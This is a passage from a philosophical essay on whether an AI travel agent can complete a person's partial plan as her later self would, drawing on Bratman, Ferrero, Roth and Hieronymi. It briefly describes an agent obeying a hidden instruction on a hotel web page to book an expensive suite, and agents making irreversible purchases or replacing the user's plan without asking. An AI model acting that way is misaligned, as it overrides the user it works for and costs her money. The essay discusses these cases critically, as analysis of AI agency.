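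This classification doesn't depend on the illusion claim. It concerns the relation between a person's plan and a system's steps, and Yao says the conditions are for diagnosing failures, not for establishing that anyone is acting together. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the classification against court decisions.

The claim itself has less support. Yao says that current systems do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge, and cites a 2004 article on the morality of artificial agents. On Bratman's own theory, none of these points settles whether the claim is true.

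The philosopher John Searle uses "we-intention" for a special attitude that he thinks can't be explained in terms of ordinary intentions. Bratman avoids the term and builds shared intention out of ordinary intentions that *we* do something. Whether an AI agent can have such an intention then depends on whether it has states that work as intentions do, which was the question in the last section. Bratman also doesn't think that acting together requires obligations. In one of his examples, two fans of Ayn Rand sing together after each has told the other that there are "no obligations".

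Common knowledge is a harder requirement for an AI agent to meet, but Bratman allows the contents of the relevant intentions to be implicit, and says that less demanding attitudes might sometimes play the same role. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, argues that young children, who have little grasp of what others think, can still share intentions by taking up the ones a more competent partner communicates to them.

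"Functional illusion" could mean that a system does everything a partner would do but is only pretending. Bratman's theory gives no reason to believe this, because it explains intentions by their functions. The term could also mean that a system behaves like a partner for a few exchanges and then fails to keep its plan. The evidence on plan-keeping supports this for many systems, but it is a claim about performance, so it may be true of some agents and not others.

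Yao's list also omits a useful test, commitment to mutual support. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, includes it among the requirements of Bratman's 1992 article. Suppose the agent can see from Ana's passport details that her passport expires a week before the flight. An agent that aims only to complete the booking can do so without telling her. If it intends that Ana go, it has a reason to tell her, since she can't go unless she renews the passport.

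### The plan Ana never mentioned

In August, Ana's father asks her on the phone to drive him to hospital on the Sunday she gets back from Lisbon. He has to be there by six in the evening. She agrees but doesn't write it down, and she doesn't think to tell the agent, because it has nothing to do with Lisbon.

The agent's instructions allow it to bring Ana home at any time on Sunday. It finds two nonrefundable flights, one at ten in the morning for 140 euros and one at seven in the evening for 80. If Ana were booking for herself, she would rule out the evening flight before comparing prices, because she plans to drive her father. The agent checks both flights against the budget, the conference and the two evenings with her brother. Both fit, so it books the evening flight, which is cheaper and gives her another afternoon in the city.

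Judged by Yao's four questions, the agent did little wrong. Ana set the goal, the flight serves it, and she permitted the booking. The only problem, which falls under the last question, is that the purchase was irreversible and the agent didn't ask. The record can't show that the flight clashes with Ana's promise to her father, because the promise was never entered in it. A court could use the record to find where an agent departed from what Ana authorised, but not from what she had planned.

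The agent may have met Bratman's condition (B), which requires the *relevant* sub-plans to mesh. These are the plans for carrying out the shared activity, and driving her father to hospital is not part of Ana's plan for her week in Lisbon. A friend travelling with her who offered to book both return flights could have made the same mistake in good faith, and we would still say that the two were planning the trip together.

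Ana's later self has to meet a stricter standard. Bratman describes a rational pressure on people to fill in their *different* plans so that, as far as they can tell, they can carry them all out. Anything in Ana's life can bear on which flight she takes, because she has to be in both places herself. An AI agent could therefore satisfy all five conditions for acting together with Ana and still not do everything her later self does.

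The qualification "as far as they can tell" is needed because later selves forget things. If Ana had forgotten the promise, she would have booked the evening flight too. If she had put it in her calendar and then forgotten it, an agent that read the calendar would have caught the clash she missed. An agent with good records will often have a better filter than the person's later self.

A mistake means something different when an agent makes it. If Ana books the evening flight while still intending to drive her father, her own plans conflict. Her plans also conflict if the agent books it, but she didn't choose the flight, and the agent's own plans are consistent because it has none about her father.

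The clash also shows that matching itineraries, like those in versions A and B, can hide a difference in how they were chosen. If the prices were swapped, so that the morning flight cost 80 euros and the evening flight 140, Ana and the agent would both choose the morning flight. Ana would choose it at either price, but the agent would choose it because it was cheaper, and its choice would fit her promise by luck, as Mara's and Jon's green paint fitted. So even when two itineraries are identical, only one of them may be a choice that her other plans would have corrected if it had conflicted with them.

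Ana could tell the agent more, but that wouldn't guarantee that it acts as she later would. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026), a paper on collaboration between people and AI systems, argues that others can't perceive a participant's implicit intentions until the participant puts them into a shared context, for instance in words. Even then, *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out, people and agents may interpret a recorded goal differently, and the record can go out of date. For example, if Ana's father moves his appointment to Monday, an agent relying on last month's note will waste sixty euros.

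Ana faces a deeper difficulty in telling the agent which plans are relevant, because that depends on the options. The promise matters to the trip only because a flight leaves Lisbon at seven on Sunday evening. Ana hasn't seen the flights, and the agent, which has, doesn't know about the promise. To be safe, she would have to list everything she intends to do that month, which would use up much of the attention she hoped to save and would mean telling the agent about her father's medical appointments.

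The agent can do something about this itself if it intends its bookings to mesh with Ana's plans. An agent that only checks for mesh will compare each flight with the plans on file and stop there. One that intends it has reason to look for ways to make the bookings fit, even with plans it can't see. It could ask whether she has to be anywhere on Sunday evening, or pay a little more for a ticket she can change. A good human assistant does this without knowing what the conflict might be, having learned that people usually have other plans.

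Yao's own remedy is a *confirmation gate*. Before any irreversible or otherwise high-risk step, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for approval. Ana reads "Sunday, departing 19:00", thinks of her father and says no. This works because the gate passes the option through her filter, so Ana makes that one decision in place of her later self and the agent only searches. Asking about every booking would save her little work. *Acting with AI* also warns that people may get used to such prompts. If Ana approves the flight from a supermarket queue after looking only at the price, she has given permission without checking the flight against her other plans.

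### Builders who never meet

Influence can run one way between people as well as within a single life. Bratman gives the example, which he credits to Seamus Miller, of a cathedral built over several generations. The early builders affect what the later ones can do, but the later builders can't affect the early ones. In this respect, he says, the case is even closer to one person's planned activity than an ordinary shared project is. He discusses it only briefly, to support the analogy between individual and shared activity, and this leaves open what it implies about handing on a partial plan.

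It seems that one agent can complete a plan that another began. Imagine that the first builders of a cathedral lay out the nave and put in foundations for a tower, but leave the tower's design to whoever comes after them. They wouldn't dig those foundations unless they expected successors. A century later, other builders who intend to continue the same work fill in what the first builders left open by designing a tower that the foundations can bear.

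It is natural to say that the cathedral's plan belongs to all its builders together, as a project that later generations joined, since the first builders didn't choose the tower and the last ones didn't choose the site. But this helps a defender of AI completers less than it first appears to. The claim was that Ana's plan is as much hers in version B as in version A, and if the cathedral is the model, she shares the plan in version B with an AI agent. Connections like (A) to (E) can amount to self-governance over time within one person because they connect one agent's choices, but between two agents the same connections amount to acting together.

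A defender could reply that Ana and the agent share less than the builders do. The builders build the cathedral together, but the agent isn't going to Lisbon. At most, Ana and the agent arrange the trip together, and the trip remains hers, as a wedding belongs to the couple even when a friend organises it. This seems right about the trip, but less clearly right about the guesthouse, which the agent arranged but which is also part of how Ana spends her week.

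Not everyone who works on a cathedral shares the plan, either. A mason might cut stone for his wages and not care whether the cathedral is finished. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro criticises theories modelled on duets and house-painting because they cannot account for activities involving very large numbers of people, such as Wikipedia. Contributors to a project like that needn't all be committed to its success. The closest match for Ana's agent may be an architect hired to design the tower. He makes real design decisions and refines the builders' plan, but he works for a fee, has no stake in the building and does not come to share the plan.

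How closely the builders direct him may affect how far the tower then expresses their own agency. Story describes a colleague who phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. She tells him to try the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk, where he finds it. Story argues that when someone takes up another person's intention like this, without deliberating about it, the action expresses both people's agency. If she had only asked him to find the document, he would have had to decide where to look. Ana's request to the agent was like this second request. The agent can act on her intention to have a bed in Lisbon that she could afford, but she gave it no intention about the old town or the conference hotel.

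## Relying on a decision already made by oneself or another

When Ana asks the agent to arrange her trip, it takes some of her decisions as given. It looks for flights to Lisbon in October without asking whether Lisbon is a good idea. People often treat their own decisions this way, for example when they choose lunch at breakfast and order it at noon without reconsidering. Philosophers have written about this at length, but much less about two similar relations that a partial plan also involves.

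A person who leaves a question open for someone to answer later, as Ana did with the lodging in March, postpones thinking about it. A person who lives with an answer that a completer has already fixed, as Ana does in October when she takes a taxi to the guesthouse on her itinerary, may never have thought about it at all. Both differ from a person who follows her own decision, because she has already done the thinking and doesn't have to repeat it.

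In version A, Ana stands in all these relations to herself. In version B, the agent follows the decision she made in March, and she leaves the choice of lodging to the agent and then lives with the result. The philosophers discuss people, mostly those who follow decisions, so applying their work to AI agents extends it.

### Dividing the labour of deliberation

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, asks how an earlier decision can guide a person later without manipulating her. Ferrero argues against the view that decisions work like incentives, with people following through to protect a reputation for steadfastness or to avoid wasting their preparations. An incentive remains after the original reasons have gone. If Ana had bet a friend 500 euros that she would go to Lisbon, she would still have a reason to go after her brother had moved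 away and the organisers had called off the conference. With an ordinary decision, she could drop the trip as soon as she saw that it no longer made sense.

Ferrero thinks decisions divide the work of deliberation over time. People deliberate when they have enough time and information, and they use the result later, when they may have neither. To explain how they can use the result without deliberating again, he borrows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons. For example, when a judge tells a juror to disregard a confession, the instruction gives the juror a reason not to weigh the confession at all. It doesn't weaken the confession or outweigh it.

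On Ferrero's account, a decision normally gives a person a reason to do what they decided and a reason to disregard every other consideration. On the morning of her flight, Ana can leave for the airport because she decided to, without comparing Lisbon with a week at home.

Commands have the same structure, but an officer's order can be legitimate even if the soldier would have chosen something else. Ferrero argues that a person's own decision has authority over her because it is good evidence of what she would decide now. His two main conditions are that her deliberation would be no better now than it was then, and that she can reasonably expect it to reach the same result. He also requires that she was fit to decide at the time, and that she deliberated from the practical standpoint she has when she acts.

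Ferrero qualifies the same-result condition by asking what Ana would conclude in conditions as good as those in which she first decided, because people often have to act when they are least able to think. After a sleepless night, she might well decide at the gate to go home, but that doesn't count against a decision she made when rested. The earlier decision also doesn't have to match what a perfectly informed person would choose, since Ana can't consult such a person before the plane leaves.

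Ferrero expects her to stay alert for obvious signs that the decision has gone wrong, such as a serious error in her original reasoning or a catastrophe that changes her priorities. If someone asks her to justify the trip, she should be able to point back to the reasons she had in March, even if she can no longer recite them, and not just say "I decided to." Otherwise she gives control of her conduct to her past self.

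When a person leaves a question to her later self, the no-better condition is reversed. Ana left the lodging open because she expected to be better placed in September, when the conference programme would be published and the prices known. The September choice has no earlier result to match. But she still needs to expect that whoever decides will share her standpoint. If she suspects that she will have quarrelled with her brother by then, she has a reason to fix the two evenings now.

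An AI agent may be even better placed to choose, because it can compare three hundred rooms overnight. So Ana's usual reason for leaving a question to her later self is also a reason for leaving it to the agent. But the same ability gives the agent less reason to follow what she has already decided. Ferrero observes that beings who could always deliberate under perfect conditions wouldn't need to make decisions about the future, because they could count on reaching the same conclusion each time. A fast agent is closer to those conditions than Ana is, so it saves little effort by treating Lisbon as settled, and if it ought to keep to Lisbon, there must be some other reason.

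### The guesthouse on the itinerary

Suppose Ana lands in Lisbon in October, and her itinerary lists the guesthouse in the old town that the agent chose. Can she rely on that choice as she would rely on her own?

At the airport, the no-better condition clearly holds. She is tired, she is searching on a phone, and most of the affordable rooms have gone. It might not have held on a quiet Sunday in September, with free cancellation and the full list of rooms in front of her. The agent had compared more rooms than she could, but she had never told it that she sleeps badly above a bar. She can therefore be right to rely on the booking in October even if she should have reconsidered it in September.

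The same-result condition is harder to assess. By stipulation, Ana would have chosen this guesthouse herself, so deliberating would have led to the same result. But Ferrero asks what she can reasonably expect, and in version B she has never seen version A, so she can judge only by the agent's record. If she disliked two of the last five hotels it found for her, she should be only modestly confident that she would have chosen this one, even though the agent is right this time.

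Ferrero's condition about standpoints also rules out some choices that match the person's own. He notes that equally rational people with the same resources can disagree because they care about different things. If the agent chose the guesthouse because a booking site paid for its position in the rankings, the choice matches Ana's but didn't come from her standpoint.

If all the conditions hold, Ana can go to the guesthouse without thinking about it again, just as she could if she had chosen it herself. This supports the view that anything able to do what the later self would do can fill her role. But the conditions show only that Ana is justified in relying on the choice, and a person can be justified in relying on a doctor's choice of treatment without having made it. Ferrero himself says that a person acts *out of* a decision only if she sees it as her own, and otherwise acts *as a result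 of* it.

A decision that works as Ferrero describes loses its force when Ana sets it aside, but she can escape an incentive only by removing or outweighing it. If the agent's booking is refundable, she can drop the guesthouse whenever she finds a good reason. If it isn't, she may stay there only because leaving would cost her 400 euros, and then she is acting as a result of the agent's choice, whether or not she agrees with it.

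Arbitrary choices need separate treatment. In Ferrero's example, he is driving to a party by one of two equally good routes and has promised a friend a lift. He tells himself in advance that he will take route A. Until he has called the friend or reached the junction where the routes divide, he can forget or reverse this choice without being irrational. After that, he has a reason to stick to the route because his friend is waiting there, and the earlier choice adds nothing to that reason. An arbitrary choice also gives no grounds to expect that the person would choose the same way again.

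Suppose the agent found two equally good guesthouses and picked one. Its pick gives Ana no reason to stay there, though the deposit or having sent her brother the address might. But she can rely on the agent's finding that the two were equally good, which took work to reach. If the itinerary lists only the chosen guesthouse, she can't see this, and she may mistake the pick for a considered judgement when she could have changed it without a reason.

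### Whether this turns one's own decision into expert advice

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think Ferrero's account gets a person's relation to her own decisions wrong, because it makes acting on a past decision just like taking advice from an expert who happens to be her past self.

They test his two main conditions on the plan to have a burrito at Taco Hut. At noon you know how hungry you are and what you feel like eating, so you can probably choose lunch better than you could at breakfast. You may also know that you often change your mind when you reconsider lunch. Both conditions fail, yet you act perfectly autonomously if you walk over and order without thinking about it again. You also don't seem to have any reason to avoid reconsidering. If you think again on the way and choose a healthier restaurant, you have done nothing wrong, and the thinking wastes your faculties no more than humming a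 nursery rhyme would.

Ferrero could reply that he is describing a standard, and he grants that many everyday decisions fall short of it. But the burrito decision doesn't seem deficient. His view is too demanding as a general account of acting on one's own decisions.

The disagreement is sharper in the Tai Chi case, where a student loses an intention after a blow to the head, wakes up in the park, and acts on the bare memory of having decided. Nefsky and Tenenbaum treat this as a rare exception. Ferrero, however, describes people as normally taking the memory of a decision, "or any other reliable record of it", as a stand-in for deliberating now, and the student has that memory. Ferrero adds that people normally keep some sense of the force of their original reasons, even when they can no longer state them, and the student has lost this. But if that loss is what makes the case abnormal, a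 reliable record of a decision isn't enough to stand in for deliberating.

When an AI agent makes a choice for Ana, she sees a record such as "guesthouse, six nights" and doesn't know the reasons behind it unless the agent supplies them. Like the Tai Chi student after the blow to the head, she has a decision without its reasons, but she didn't make the decision herself. So Ferrero's conditions remain useful for version B despite Nefsky and Tenenbaum's objection. They are too strict for Ana's own decision about lunch, but they are about right for deciding whether to rely on an agent's choice of lodging.

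This gives the later self an exemption that the AI agent lacks. Ana can go to a guesthouse she chose without asking how good she was at choosing, but if the agent chose it, she needs some evidence that it chooses well. In the argument from sameness of agent, this exemption appeared as the claim that no further warrant is needed, and the burrito example shows how much the exemption allows.

### Trust without checking

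Ferrero discusses a different answer, given by Hinchman, whose view of self-trust came up in connection with regret. Hinchman thinks a person follows her past decision because she trusts a past self who is worthy of trust. In a 2003 article, he rejects the idea that the decision matters as inductive evidence about what she would decide now. Someone who panics before every flight could reliably predict that she would decide to stay at home, but that prediction doesn't tell her what to do.

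Ferrero accepts this but asks what makes the past self trustworthy, because different grounds for trust support different kinds of reliance. The same question applies to an AI agent. Ana might trust the agent because its last ten bookings suited her, because the firm that sells it will refund mistakes, or out of habit. The agent's good record supports the expectation that she would have chosen the same guesthouse. The refund supports only the expectation that a bad choice won't cost her much, and habit supports neither expectation.

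A third account starts from the philosopher Tyler Burge's argument that people are entitled to rely on what they remember, or on what others tell them, without first proving the source reliable. The philosopher Abraham Sesshu Roth applies this idea to intentions. If Ana chose Lisbon on good grounds in March and kept the intention, she has kept those grounds too. In October she can rely on her choice without finding the grounds again, unless she has a reason to doubt it. This account fits the burrito example better than Ferrero's conditions do. Roth thinks the same entitlement can also pass between people.

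### Acting directly on another person's intention

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues against the assumption that a person can act only on her own intentions. Suppose Lisa tells Roth she wants him to go to the store. On the usual view, her intention is at most something for him to consider in deciding whether to go. If he goes, he acts on his own decision, and in Roth's terms he has *re-issued* her intention.

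Roth thinks people often act on a decision without making it again. He notes that they normally do this with their own decisions. If Ana had to decide again every time she acted on her March plan, she would have settled nothing in March. Her intention lasts until she acts on it. Roth argues that an intention sometimes lasts in the same way when it passes from one person to another. For example, Lisa decides that a man will go to the store, and he understands and goes. He intends to go, so she isn't controlling his body from a distance. But Lisa made the decision, and if someone asks why he is buying so many lemons, he may have to refer them to her.

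For him to rely on Lisa's decision about shopping, she needs the *authority* to settle what he does, and he needs an *entitlement* to treat her conclusion as sound. Roth thinks agreement explains less of this than it seems to. If he hears what Lisa wants before he grants her authority over it, then in granting the authority he is deciding whether to do what she wants, and her intention hasn't settled anything. And letting her tell him what to do gives him no grounds for thinking that what she says is right. For that he also needs a warranted belief that she is competent.

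Roth therefore sketches an alternative, in which people have limited authority over one another because they are social, much as they have authority over their own futures because they live through time. For example, one stranger at the scene of an accident tells another to call an ambulance, and the second does. There may be no time to assess anyone's competence, and the second stranger makes no mistake by not trying. This authority is narrow, and any good reason for doubt defeats it.

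In version B, the agent can act directly on Ana's intention, and Ana can act directly on the agent's. The agent does so when it acts on her intention to spend a week in Lisbon. Because she settled the matter, the agent doesn't need to work out again whether Lisbon is best, even if it could do so easily. This gives the agent a reason to leave the choice of Lisbon alone, which the division of labour couldn't. But Roth's thesis covers only what Ana settled, and she never settled on a guesthouse.

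Ana, in turn, acts on the agent's intention that she stay at that guesthouse. If she studies the itinerary and decides the guesthouse will do, she adopts the intention by re-issuing it. If she just follows the itinerary, she acts on the intention directly. Roth says that an intention someone acts on in this way is, in an important sense, not fully that person's own. So even if, on his thesis, Ana could rely on an agent as easily as on herself, the guesthouse would still be the agent's choice.

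If an agent has to ask for confirmation, the person still settles the question. Roth says that when one person decides what another will do, the one who will act can contribute to the deliberation, for instance by mentioning preferences. But if the decision takes effect only once that person ratifies it, he says, it isn't an intention that settles anything for them. So an agent that has to wait for confirmation has only proposed a guesthouse, not chosen one.

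His second explanation of authority applies less well to AI agents. People learn over a lifetime when to act on a stranger's word, and they share with the stranger the needs that make doing so reasonable. Users have no such history with an AI agent. In tests on unsolvable tasks, older models almost never detected that no plan could succeed, and this kind of evidence defeats a default reason to rely on an agent's decisions. Ana would do better to rely on agreement together with warranted judgement. After seeing how the agent handles a weekend trip, she can tell it in advance to book whatever it thinks best within her budget.

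### What the parties owe each other

Roth uses acting on another's intention to explain what people owe each other when they do something together. In an example he takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Jack and Sue are out for a walk, and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. A passer-by might think Jack is rude, but Sue can complain in a way the passer-by can't, because Jack is committed *to her* to keep pace. Roth calls a commitment from one participant to the other *contralateral*. Each participant also has a commitment to themselves, which he calls *ipsilateral*.

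He doubts that ordinary moral duties explain contralateral commitments. A promise would give Sue a special claim, but most people who go for a walk haven't promised anything, and withdrawing from a walk takes less justification than breaking a promise. His own explanation builds on commitments to oneself. A person who drops her intention for no reason lets herself down, because she had the authority to set that goal. If Jack is acting directly on Sue's intention that they walk, she had the authority to set the goal, so he lets her down by striding ahead.

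Sue also owes it to Jack not to dawdle until they can't go on, because he is entitled to rely on her conclusion that they will walk. Roth returns to these mutual ties in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (2014), which addresses a puzzle about how such an activity starts. An intention settles a question, so if Sue intends that *they* walk, she seems to settle what Jack will do as well, and it is then hard to see how he shares in the decision.

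The philosopher David Velleman proposed a solution in which each person's intention is conditional on the other's. Sue intends that they walk together if Jack intends it too, and Jack intends that they walk together if Sue does. Roth replies that this doesn't settle whether they will walk. If Sue's intention depends on Jack's and his depends on hers, then hers depends on itself, and it is as compatible with staying at home as with going out. He compares this to someone who intends to give you a thousand dollars unless he snaps his fingers in the next minute. That person can get out of it so easily that he has hardly committed himself. An agent and its client can end up in the same position. If the agent will reserve a room once Ana commits to dates, and Ana will commit to dates once the agent has a room, both can keep their word without ever booking anything.

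Roth's solution in the 2014 paper is that one party sometimes has authority to settle what both will do, and the other is entitled to act on that party's judgement. The person who acts on it treats it much as she treats a decision of her own, so neither has to override the other. In version B, this explains how Ana can leave lodging to the agent without losing her autonomy, provided that she is entitled to act on its judgement.

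It is unclear whether an AI agent can owe Ana anything if nobody can hold it to account. If Jack keeps racing ahead, Sue can be annoyed, he can apologise, and she can refuse to walk with him again. The agent can produce an apology, but it loses nothing by having let Ana down. If the booking costs her money, she has to claim against the company that sells the agent, and a court or a consumer body can help her. Outsiders can enforce the company's obligation, which is the feature Roth used to distinguish ordinary moral obligations from contralateral commitments.

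Roth thinks a participant's complaint is part of the activity itself, which makes the agent's case less hopeless. Someone assembling a shelf says "no, that piece goes here" and moves the piece, and the criticism helps get the shelf built. Ana's complaints to the agent can work the same way. When she writes that the room is above a bar, the agent finds another, and the correction works even if she doesn't blame the agent and it feels no remorse.

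Such corrections are contralateral, though, only if Ana has a standing to make them that others lack. An agent that changes course for anyone who addresses it, for example by obeying a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page to book the most expensive suite, isn't committed to Ana in particular, even if it answers her messages politely. An agent that accepts her corrections and refuses the web page's instruction meets at least the behavioral part of the commitment.

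A commitment from the person to the agent is harder to find. If Ana asks a human assistant to find her a room and then books one herself without saying so, she has wasted the assistant's time and owes them an explanation. If she does the same with an AI agent, she may end up paying for two rooms, so she has a good reason to tell it about her booking. But she doesn't seem to owe it an explanation, unless it turns out that people can wrong AI agents. Roth allows one participant to take the lead in a shared activity, but he still holds that the commitments run both ways. With present AI agents, they may run only from the agent to the person.

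### When the plan has to change

Plans need changing more often than abandoning, and an agent that handles Ana's trip for a month will have to make some changes. It has to distinguish changes that still fill in her plan from those that replace it.

Many apparent reasons to change a decision turn out not to be. Ferrero distinguishes reopening a question from considering whether to reopen it. If the guesthouse emails about building work next door, the agent can ask how noisy it will be, learn that the work ends in September, and keep the booking. The agent hasn't departed from the original decision, however long the inquiry took.

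He also describes decisions that close a deliberation before the person has considered everything. New information isn't automatically a reason to reconsider them, because the person knew when she stopped that there would be more to find. If the agent stops after comparing forty rooms and a forty-first turns up for six euros less, that alone is no reason to start again. A whole new list of rooms coming onto the market would be a reason, because the agent would then be in a much better position to choose.

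Now suppose a burst pipe closes the guesthouse a week before the trip, and the agent books another in the next street at a similar price. Ferrero holds that someone who autonomously follows through on a decision acts on the reasons she had when she made it, or on a "rational development" of them, which includes making them more detailed or specific in light of what she has learned since. The new booking easily meets this test, because the guesthouse is close to where Ana meant to stay and she can still afford it.

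The case is harder if her brother takes a job in Porto and moves there on the first of October. The agent could keep the week in Lisbon and book a day trip by train so that Ana can see him, or it could move the whole trip to Porto and give up the conference. Booking the train refines her plan because it adds a means to something she had already settled, though she may miss a day of the conference. Moving the trip to Porto would be a new plan, even if Ana would have been delighted with it, because it changes the city she had chosen and serves one of her reasons for going at the expense of the other.

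The wording of her instructions doesn't reliably show whether the agent is completing her plan or planning something else. If she said that any week in October would do, the agent could move the trip to a week when her brother is on holiday and save eighty euros. She allowed those dates, but the change doesn't build on any reason she had. The older Russian who gave the peasants the marshes also stayed within his wording. An agent that books a slightly more expensive room because the budget hotel has closed may break an explicit limit and still be closer to her plan. It should probably ask her first because of the limit, not because it has started planning something else.

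A person's authority to change a plan can extend beyond what was explicitly agreed. Roth imagines putting a friend who knows modern art in charge of a day at a museum, then finding the museum too crowded. The friend should be able to settle the matter by suggesting somewhere else, even though the agreement strictly covered only the museum. Roth argues that nobody can list in advance all the reasonable ways to revise a plan, so an account that bases authority only on prior agreement gives the friend too little.

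Ana and her agent face the same difficulty, except that the friend in the museum is standing next to the person who could object. Roth describes a range of views about when a participant may change a shared plan. At one end, a change of mind is enough, and at the other, everyone has to consent. In between, a participant may make a reasonable change that the others can then challenge. This middle view suits an agent that swaps one refundable room for another and tells Ana at once, since she can reverse the swap. It doesn't suit buying a non-refundable ticket, because she couldn't undo the purchase by challenging it, so the agent needs her consent first.

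Sometimes the agent can't get a new decision from the person. Roth notes that a person's authority over what another does may be blocked if events defeat the person's decision while they are unavailable to revise it. If the brother's move becomes known while Ana is in hospital without her phone, the agent may no longer be able to rely on her March decision. It could hold refundable rooms in both cities until she answers, which would leave her plan unfinished but let her complete it later.

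Small changes can also add up. The agent might move Ana's booking to a guesthouse in a cheaper district, then shorten the stay by a night to suit a flight, then drop an evening with her brother because the new district is too far away. Each change could be sensible given the one before, but Ana would end up with five nights on the edge of the city and one dinner. An agent that compares each change only with the last version will miss this. It has to compare the result with what she decided in March, so it needs a record of her reasons as well as her bookings.

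Ana's later self is less restricted than the agent. She can drift away from the March plan by the same steps, and if she likes the result, she has changed her mind. If she drops Lisbon for Porto, she replaces her own plan with another. If the agent makes that switch without asking, Ana has tickets to Porto while she still intends to go to Lisbon.

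## Predicting what a person would choose and choosing for them

An agent that finishes Ana's trip well will usually book what she would have booked herself. This suggests that an AI agent can take the later self's place if it picks what that self would have picked. This test explains why a careless agent fails, and researchers can measure how close an agent comes to passing it. In version B, the agent passes by stipulation.

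If the right test of an AI's completion is whether it matches what the person's later self would choose, better models will eventually pass. But predicting what someone would choose is different from deciding what to choose, and sometimes nobody could predict it, because nothing about the person determines the choice in advance.

### Whether you will and whether to

You might expect to lose a match because you predict it, knowing your opponent is stronger, or because you have decided to, perhaps to save your strength for the next one. Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft written for the Aristotelian Society, traces the difference to the question you answer. When you predict, you use evidence to answer whether you *will* lose, a question you could ask about anybody, and you form a belief about yourself. Deciding means answering whether *to* lose, which you can ask only about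 yourself. You answer it with whatever you think counts for or against losing, and you form an intention.

Hieronymi is writing about people, but the distinction also applies to an agent that has five years of Ana's bookings. The agent can predict whether Ana will take the guesthouse in the old town, and she stayed in the old town on four of her last five trips, which is good evidence that she will. When Ana decides whether to take the guesthouse, she thinks about the walk to her brother's flat and the noise at night, and she needn't consider where she stayed before.

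The agent must also decide whether to book the guesthouse. It can book it because Ana would. Its reason is then a fact about Ana, whereas her reasons would have been facts about the guesthouse.

In another of Hieronymi's examples, neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that they will get you to take a walk at lunchtime, without making you do anything out of character. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. But the prediction doesn't make you walk. To walk intentionally, you still have to decide to, and you will decide because of some reason for taking a walk.

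A person who knows what she will do therefore still has to decide to do it. An agent that acts on its predictions removes that step. Ana ends up with a room, although she never decided whether to stay there.

A defender of the matching test could reply that the agent needn't predict Ana's choice from statistics. It could consider the guesthouse as she would, noting that it is close to her brother and quiet at night. Hieronymi grants that close friends predict each other this way, by knowing how the other will reason with the facts. Such an agent would consider the same facts as Ana, but it would give weight to the brother's flat only because she does. She should want this, because an agent that cared about her brother on its own account might keep the dinner after she and her brother had quarrelled.

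### Living with a forecast of one's own choice

Philosophers influenced by Kant have held that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints, so a person can't decide to do something while she is certain she will do it. If they were right, an agent would interfere with Ana's choice just by showing her its forecast.

Hieronymi disagrees, because people can often predict what they will choose and still decide for themselves. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend and say you know you will, but you haven't decided, and you don't yet see the reasons as clearly as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you become more confident in the prediction. You can be certain of the outcome and still decide on it, as long as you think it depends on your decision. Similarly, Ana can read that she will probably choose the guesthouse on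 the hill, believe it, and then work out whether to choose it.

Ana could also read the forecast and treat the question as settled. Sartre called one form of self-deception *bad faith*, and on Hieronymi's reading it includes pretending that a prediction settles what you will do without your having to decide. The pretence normally fails, because whatever you then do intentionally comes from your own decision. But if an agent will book the room, Ana can leave the choice to it by doing nothing. She deceives nobody if she knows she has handed the choice over, though she would be closer to bad faith if she said afterwards that she had effectively chosen the guesthouse because the agent had predicted she would.

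The matching test works less well when the person would choose badly. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, has strong reason to write a review and knows that he will put it off. An assistant that did what he would have done would also put it off, and it would pass the test. On a tired evening in September, Ana would choose the hotel with the rooftop pool and use up her budget by Tuesday, and a perfectly accurate agent would book it for her.

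A better target is what the later self would have chosen when thinking well by her own standards. Studies that compare a model's answers with people's actual choices don't measure this, and someone has to judge which of Ana's predictable choices are lapses.

An agent that predicts a person's lapse also has to decide what to do about it. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre betrays a friend's secret now to impress the popular crowd, reasoning that he would have let it slip eventually. White objects that Pierre is taking advantage of his own weakness. But White accepts a version in which Pierre tells the secret early because telling it later would harm his friend more. Hieronymi judges the next-best plan by whether it still reflects the reasons the person wants to act on.

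An agent that expects Ana to overspend on restaurants faces the same choice. It could conclude that the budget is lost anyway and book a more expensive room, like the Pierre who wanted to be popular, or it could limit the damage to her budget by looking for a guesthouse with a kitchen.

### How well language models predict a particular person

Researchers test prediction with *digital twins*, language models given information about a real person and instructed to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on current issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes, took a personality test and played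 five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games.

Participants answered the survey twice because people don't always give the same answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, the simulations in the 2024 version matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own. The 85% is the ratio of those two accuracies, not the share of answers the simulations got right.

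The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given only a person's demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of their survey answers, barely better than the 59.3% from always giving the sample's most common answer. It matched 69.4% when given the person's interview, and 72.8% when given the interview and other survey answers. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. So, at least for attitudes, the interview and other survey answers together closed well over half the gap between guessing from demographics and the person's own consistency. Even after the researchers deleted four-fifths of the interview transcript, the model still matched 67.1%.

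The results were different in games where people decided how much money to share, or how far to trust a stranger with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fully informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations with only demographics missed by 0.27, and guessing the sample average missed by 0.28. People's later choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people say they value but not how those values affect behaviour when incentives change. Ana's bookings also involve money, so what she has told the agent about her values may help it less than the survey results suggest.

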